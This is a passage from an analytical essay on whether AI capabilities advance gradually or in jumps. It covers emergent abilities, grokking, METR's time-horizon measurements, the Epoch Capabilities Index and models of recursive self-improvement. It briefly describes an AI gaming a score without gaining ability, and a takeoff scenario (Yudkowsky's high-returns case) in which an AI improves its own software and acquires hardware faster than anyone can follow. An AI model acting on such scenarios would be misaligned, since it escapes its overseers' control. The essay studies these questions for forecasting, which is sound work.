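The rule still allows some technologies that were the first of their kind. The table includes the first nuclear weapon and the first transatlantic telegraph because each also improved something people already measured. AI Impacts argues that any important first would do the same. It can find only trivial examples of technologies that started high on a new measure, such as the first airplane's 40-foot wingspan.

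The survey is harder to apply to Deutsch's position. He thinks present AI creates no explanations, so an AGI would be the first machine to create any. The broader measure is the number of explanations created by anyone, human or machine. Billions of people contribute to it, so one AGI with a person's ability would hardly change the total. The total would jump only if developers could run millions of copies cheaply.

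AI Impacts replies to arguments from copying that new software usually replaces slightly worse software that is already widespread, so copying alone causes no jump. But if Deutsch is right, there is no slightly worse explainer for the copies to replace. The base rate therefore applies to AGI only if weaker systems already do part of the same work. Someone who denies that can consistently set the base rate aside, but it is harder to deny now that AI proves theorems and completes research jobs.

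### Emergent abilities and the scoring of tests

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 across a wide range of smaller sizes scored close to zero on arithmetic such as adding three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion weights did clearly better.

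Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the jump. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, came from two scoring rules. One requires an exactly correct answer, and the other checks whether the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, GPT-3's scores improved smoothly with size. Tests with more problems also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. Short tests can miss this, because a model that gets one problem in a thousand right will score zero on most tests of a hundred problems.

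The effect is large when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes 50 steps with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

On a task with many steps, raising accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 percent can turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. If researchers measure only completed tasks, the ability seems to appear from almost nothing, even though measuring single steps would have let them see it coming.

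The jump is still real, even though this explains it. Wei answered on his blog that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, not a number close to it. A company that needs all 50 steps done correctly has no use for a model that gets 90 percent of them right. The two views are compatible. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that some jumps are predictable, which matters for forecasting, but those jumps can still be abrupt for users, as Wei argued.

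The steps in real tasks are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, found that LLMs became less accurate per step as they worked through long tasks made of very simple steps. One reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. A single added skill, such as checking its own work, can also cause a large jump in what a system can finish. If a model with 95 percent accuracy per step learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, its accuracy per step would rise to 99.5 percent and its chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 8 to 78 percent.

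Other work has found abrupt changes that remain even when models get partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models performed at chance on several tests until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved, even when measured with smoother scores. The researchers could use this error to predict when a model would improve, but only after they had seen the level at which improvement began.

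*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, partly reconciles the two sides. They trained many small networks of each size on the same tasks, changing only the random numbers that each network started from. On some tasks, a network either learned a general method or failed, with few results in between. Larger networks succeeded more often, and the success rate changed continuously with size. Suppose the rate rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent over five sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size may well see failures at the smaller sizes and successes at the larger ones, although the odds have risen evenly. For a company that can afford only one large training run, the jump would be real, and the size at which it came would depend partly on luck.

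### What builds up before a network groks

Grokking is a jump that happens while a single network trains. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI, who described it in 2022, trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. One network memorized its examples almost perfectly within a thousand training steps but still failed on new ones. After nearly a million steps, it got the new ones right too. Ruthenis cites such cases to support his theory that a core of general intelligence could form abruptly.

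Neel Nanda and colleagues found out what one such network was doing in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network treats each number *a* as an angle, θₐ = 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how many times the sequence of 113 numbers wraps around the circle. It combines two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry:

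cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

Adding angles drops whole turns, as on a clock. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. It repeats this for a few values of *k* and adds the scores, so the correct answer stands out.

Nanda and colleagues then looked for this method in earlier versions of the network. They removed the parts of the network's output that depended on those values of *k* and measured how much worse it did on its training examples. The network memorized during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method grew steadily stronger while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly only in the last stage, as the network lost what it had memorized. The training procedure penalized large weights, and the general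 method needed less total weight than memorized answers did.

The jump was therefore the visible end of a gradual process. But the researchers could measure that process only after studying the finished network and working out its method, so nobody could have used their measure to predict that this network was about to grok.

Grokking usually needs conditions that LLM training mostly lacks, such as a small set of examples repeated thousands of times. An LLM is trained on much of its text only once or a few times, and it learns many things at once. In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou looked for grokking in saved versions of OLMoE, an LLM with seven billion weights. They reported that it occurs, but at different times for different groups of data. Such local changes would tend to average out across the whole model.

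Larger networks show at least one abrupt change that affects many tasks. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied networks of up to 13 billion weights and found that they quickly form components called induction heads early in training. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. If a story has mentioned "Mrs. Dalloway" once, the head helps to predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs." appears. As these components formed, the networks became much better at using earlier text, and the average penalty showed a visible bump, so the jump was real even by a smooth measure. But it came long before the models could do anything like general reasoning, and it produced only one useful kind of component.

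### How the length of tasks has grown

Checking whether AI as a whole has jumped requires a measure that covers many models over several years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a measure based on how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

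Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors at METR (2025) found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 50 minutes. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and its update (METR, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The choice of tasks therefore affects the estimated growth, which was about sevenfold a year on the new set and nearly fivefold on the old. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

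By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could no longer determine the limits of their abilities. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR began treating any horizon above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success required judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful.

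The dispute over scoring applies here too, because measuring tasks in minutes of human time is also a choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a steady rate would seem to leap through the first range and then slow down. Since the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, part of their earlier growth may have come from the scale.

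The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

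The horizon can also grow exponentially without crossing a threshold. In the table of 50-step tasks, halving the error rate per step from 10 to 5 percent doubled the number of steps a model could complete with 50 percent reliability. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, that number keeps doubling.

AI progress on work inside companies may differ from the benchmark trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, so a large gap is unsurprising. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.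 This slower growth matters more for a forecast than the gap does, though four months is a short period.

### A steeper line or a jump

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with the LLMs Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year.

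Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up, using the index, METR's horizons and two sets of narrower tests. The researchers fitted several curves to older results and checked how well each predicted newer ones. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

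A one-time jump and a faster rate of increase can look alike for a while. Suppose an index rising by 6 points a year jumps by 10 and then continues at 6, while another starts rising by 14 a year without a jump. After 15 months both have gained 17.5 points, but after three years the first has gained 28 and the second 42. By late 2026 enough time had passed to tell these cases apart. The best score rose from about 137 in September 2024 to 174 in November 2026, or roughly 17 points a year, so a single jump cannot explain the scores.

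The jump itself was too small to count in AI Impacts' survey of technology. The record before September 2024 was 130, set in June. At 6 points a year, it would have reached about 131.4 by the time OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The extra 5.2 points equal a little under a year of progress at the earlier rate. But the faster trend that began around the same time has since added far more, much as happened with superconductors.

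The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with the rate rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. Developers were changing several things at once, including how they trained models and how much computing the models used to answer. Curves that bend gradually upward also fitted the data well, so the data do not prove that the rate changed suddenly.

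There may have been a further change in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on November 9, above the trend for reasoning models. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had scored about 162.5 in June. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by November, so the new score came roughly five months early. Scores are uncertain by around three points either way, and Bogaart and her co-authors describe the result as a single data point.

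Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes a similar finding by METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a pseudonymous post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with one new family of models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well. With so few models, it is hard to tell which pattern is right. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had relied on in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

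### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

An index can rise smoothly even when individual skills improve suddenly. Suppose a model has 1,000 skills to learn and fully learns one each day. Its average score rises by a tenth of a percentage point a day, so the graph is a straight line even though the model learned each skill suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that LLMs learn somewhat like this. If common skills come first and rare ones later, many small jumps can add up to the smooth curves that developers see.

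Some dangers depend on a single skill. A model that suddenly became good at breaking into computers could do harm before its average score across many skills changed noticeably. The trend in a general index gives little warning of such a jump, so developers have to test dangerous skills separately.

A leap to general intelligence would require many skills to improve at the same time, but so far they have improved unevenly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study of acceleration, which allows models only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The measures that did speed up mostly test mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. This pattern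 suggests that much of the faster progress came from training on particular kinds of work, because a single new general ability should have sped up progress on the unusual problems too.

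## How AI that improves AI could bring rapid change without a threshold

If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR concluded it is at Anthropic, progress could become extremely fast without any AI crossing a line between limited and general intelligence. Recursive self-improvement requires that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and that the gains from that research don't shrink too quickly. It doesn't require an algorithm that nobody has found, as Byrnes's forecast does, or a core that a system either has or lacks, as Ruthenis's does.

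### From Good's machine to a growing workforce

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, described how machines could improve machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

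Rapid change would not follow if each generation added less than the one before. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving. The latest machine would never be more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Yudkowsky made the size of these gains his central question in 2013. He called them returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra thinking power an AI gains by using its thinking to improve AI. To show how much the details matter, he described the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released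 almost immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each cycle takes and how much it adds.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI that improves AI, depending on the returns from that work. If returns are low, progress stalls, because millions of brilliant AIs working on nearly exhausted problems achieve little more than one would. If returns are moderate, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If they are high, an AI improves its own software and acquires more hardware so quickly that no one else can keep up. He favored high returns, and his argument doesn't depend on a special kind of thought. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but none of them let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Software can be edited,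 so an AI that makes advances in AI research can use them to improve itself.

Recent work describes self-improving AI more as a workforce than as a single machine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better and faster AI systems effectively add researchers, who then build still better systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define the result to look for as self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. They point out that fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may hold up the work.

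### A simple model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do with it. Let *R* be all the research done so far, and suppose that

*A* = *R*ʳ.

The exponent *r* measures how much research improves software. Doubling total research multiplies software quality by 2ʳ. (This *r* is different from the number of further ideas each idea produces in Turing's comparison with an atomic pile.) Suppose also that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *A*.

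Doubling *A* requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing it is twice as productive, so the time changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 2, each doubling requires about 1.41 times as much research as the last but takes about 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

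| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With *r* = 2, all the doublings after the first fit into 29 months, however many there are, so the whole process takes about 41 months.

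Nothing in this model separates one kind of mind from another, and the last AI has a thousand times as much of what the first one had. Even while the process is under way, it is hard to tell whether *r* is above or below the special value of 1. With *r* at 0.95, each doubling takes about 4 percent longer than the last, and with *r* at 1.05 it takes about 3 percent less time. Ten doublings take nearly 12 years in the first case and nearly 9 in the second, and the two paths look almost the same for the first few years.

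People still do some of the research, and AI's share rises task by task. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but he finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest.

The model also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. A thousandfold rise in *A* could mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, none of them more intelligent than before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says models of this type describe a "labour explosion". He thinks they give something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

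### Why growth cannot become infinite

For any *r* above 1, software quality in the model doubles infinitely many times in a finite period, and so becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then, as a model of unlimited population growth does when food runs short.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling every two years. If AI took over designing chips, each doubling would also double the speed of the designers, so the next would take one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The entire infinite series of doublings would take four years. But the twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, which is too short a time to manufacture new chips.

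Ord's general point is about generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. If every trip takes at least some fixed time, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total improvement by that date is finite. Shortening the trips removes this limit only if they shorten fast enough. Trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to an unlimited time, so the improvement never becomes infinite, but infinitely many trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would fit into two years. A real loop would soon reach a minimum generation time, because training a large model and testing the result both take time.

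Growth can still be very fast with a minimum doubling time. If *r* = 2 and no doubling can take less than a month, the first eight doublings take a little over three years, as before. Software quality then doubles every month, or grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape eventually, but say that nobody knows where the bend would come. The curve could flatten only after AI has far surpassed human ability.

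### Estimates of *r*

One can estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research on it has grown. If both triple in a year, *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, which rises when training a model of a given ability takes less computing. For the first stage of training, the estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to about threefold. One estimate for the whole training process is tenfold. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold.

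If total research effort has tripled each year, a 1.5-fold annual gain in efficiency implies an *r* of about 0.4, a threefold gain implies 1, and a tenfold gain implies 2.1. By this rough calculation, the existing data are consistent with both a loop that dies away and one that speeds up sharply. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who study how fast an AI takeoff could be, used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

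The simple model also assumes that doubling software quality doubles the amount of research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues test the whole feedback loop more directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents came into use, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

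The difference between 9 and 15 percent a point grows large because percentages compound. After late 2024, the best models gained 14 points a year. A gain of that size makes research about 3.3 times as productive at 9 percent a point, and about 7 times as productive at 15 percent. On these figures, the loop was helping a great deal but was too weak to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and note that the 9 percent figure seems to be rising.

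### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI research takes computing as well as thought. Researchers train small models, compare the results and then test the best ideas at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

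Suppose AI made research labor a hundred times as plentiful while the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same. If labor could fully replace experiments, and both had contributed equally at the start, progress would be about 50 times as fast. If progress were proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing (a Cobb-Douglas relation), it would be 10 times as fast. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, progress would not speed up at all, because the supply of chips would limit how many ideas could be tested.

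Researchers do not know which case is closest to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applied two economic models to company data and reached opposite answers. In the first, labor substituted well for computing. The second included the fact that experiments near the size of the largest AI models become more expensive every year, and it showed labor to be almost useless without more chips. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at full scale. If they can, a large AI workforce can make progress on a fixed supply of chips.

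AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI learns to improve one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that use.

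Slow experiments limit how fast AI can improve AI, even when chips are plentiful. If a test takes three weeks to run, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still waits three weeks for the result. Running more tests in parallel helps only when none depends on another's result.

These limits can loosen. More useful AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This second loop is slower than the first because factories and power plants take years to build, but it already operates inside individual companies. Effective computing would grow quickly even if AI gave researchers no help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware multiplies it by about 1.5 a year, larger investments by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. They round the combined growth down to tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billionfold in a decade, although they say nobody can be sure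 how much ability the extra computing would add.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

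Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included some recent internal models, so people who see only released models may underestimate the acceleration.

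Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The index also covers well-specified tasks, in which the goal is clear and somebody can check the answer. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

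METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also reports that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026) works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is a colleague of the people who wrote the assessment but did not take part in it. AI models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the growth and only algorithmic progress sped up, its rate would have to triple for the overall rate to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of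 the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

She then assumes that new algorithms depend equally on labor and on computing for experiments, as in the Cobb-Douglas case above. With the same computing, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Months of faster progress also use up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. By her calculation, AI could make researchers ten times as productive while the models they build improve only twice as fast.

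Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, and that analysis bears on the question that the economic models leave most open.

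Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI makes AI research go about twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

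### Evidence from OpenAI, TasteVal and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's November figures measure how often AI finishes a research job, not how fast the resulting models improve. Its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour jobs unaided in October, but that average covers very different kinds of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If AI did 79 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish nearly five times as fast. At 25 percent, it would finish only a third faster. Writing the serving code will therefore hold up a company that needs both kinds of work.

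TasteVal tests how well AI chooses experiments, the skill that could do most to ease a shortage of computing. On its eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. Claude made 2.3 times as much progress as the best human experts with the same amount of computing, and the efficiency of AI models on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If all of a laboratory's experiments became 2.3 times as informative, it would in effect have 2.3 times as many chips for research. But the tasks were much smaller than the training of a leading model, so the result doesn't show that AI can also save computing on the largest experiments.

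By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

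The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady. AI would then be a major cause of that progress without speeding it up. Google DeepMind may also have changed within a few weeks, or its chief may have used the term more loosely than the October report did. So far, the evidence for a doubling of speed comes from one company and does not describe the whole industry.

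### Patel and Naam on where the loop leads

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Ramez Naam draw different conclusions from such evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automating AI research to compress an enormous amount of progress into a single year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

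Patel relies partly on how quickly laboratories have handed work to AI. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of users among researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, and they would look much the same if the extra work brought steeply diminishing returns.

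Patel's main argument is that progress in mathematics suggests what could happen in AI research. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 they were settling problems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Patel accepts Ord's observation, made in a separate essay, that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful new questions in mathematics, but he argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so a proof that nobody can follow partly disappoints them, while AI companies mostly want methods that work and can use them without knowing why they work. He also thinks that much of AI research consists of persistent testing and combining known ideas. As an example, he reports an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

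One critic objected that improving a score is easy compared with choosing a score worth improving, since an AI may learn to raise the number without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be hard to cheat on, but people had to think of them, and the AI-designed tests in the update by Kinniment and colleagues were of no use to METR. Choosing a score worth improving is therefore still part of the work that people have to do.

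Another reader told Patel that AI does nothing so impressive in an ordinary job. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he expects a narrow advantage in AI research to be enough, because that research will produce more general systems. Cunningham and colleagues model the possibility that it won't, with AI getting better at optimizing algorithms while its other abilities lag for lack of suitable data. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

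He also paid for a study of why the first stage of training had improved since 2019. It found that better data contributed more than better network designs, but most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in other fields, so AI could probably do it too. This answers the worry about data for skills that models can learn from text, but answers it less well for skills that people learn by running a business or treating patients.

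Naam's argument is about how fast the returns diminish. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas become harder to find, and that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He could therefore accept every success that Patel lists and still expect no explosion. His essay charts the loop's strength using Cunningham and colleagues' model, yet their rough figures of 9 and 15 percent imply that a loop less than twice as strong would be enough for an explosion. Estimates of the same loop can thus differ severalfold, so neither is strong evidence alone.

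Naam also wrote in September that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published in November, weakens this point, because a company that doubles its pace within a year is clearly accelerating. But the report does not show that the loop can sustain itself, which would mean that progress kept speeding up without growth in computing. Anthropic's supply of computing was growing throughout. Patel's forecast in effect extrapolates from one doubling of speed to another, which requires assuming that the second will come as easily as the first.

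Patel gives better evidence that AI is already changing the pace of research, while Naam better explains why that pace might level off. Their expectations overlap more than the word "explosion" suggests, since Naam also expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. Even if AI companies doubled their rate of progress once and never accelerated again, they would make ten years of progress at the old rate in five years.

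Whether AI progress accelerates further depends on quantities that AI companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how many of their technical advances come from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the computing those systems use.

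## How each position shapes forecasts and fears

Patel and Naam disagree about how strong one feedback loop is, but both expect AI to keep improving very quickly, so many of the same preparations would suit them. People who disagree about what general intelligence is have less in common. A safety plan designed for gradual progress may fail if general intelligence arrives suddenly, and someone who prepares only for a sudden arrival may neglect dangers that already exist.

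### Five positions and the warning each allows

Someone who thinks no program can do what a mind does, as Landgrebe and Smith do, expects no takeoff. Benchmark scores may keep rising, but on this view they don't measure general intelligence, so nobody can use them to predict when a machine will think. The remaining dangers come from people who misuse AI or trust it too much, and they call for ordinary product safety, security and regulation. These dangers can still be serious, because a program doesn't have to think to break into a hospital's computers.

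If AI differs from people only in degree and improves at a moderate, steady pace, takeoff will last many years. Forecasters can extend existing trends, and developers can find a fault in one model, fix it and check the repair in the next. This favors testing current systems, reporting incidents and tightening the rules as abilities grow. That approach assumes that strong systems will fail in much the same ways as weak ones, which smoothly rising test scores do not guarantee.

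Smooth progress can still be very fast, which leaves less time to act on warning signs. Suppose developers plan to take precautions once a model comes within ten points of a dangerous level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores rose by 14 points a year, they would have almost nine months before a model reached that level. At 28 points a year, they would have a little over four months.

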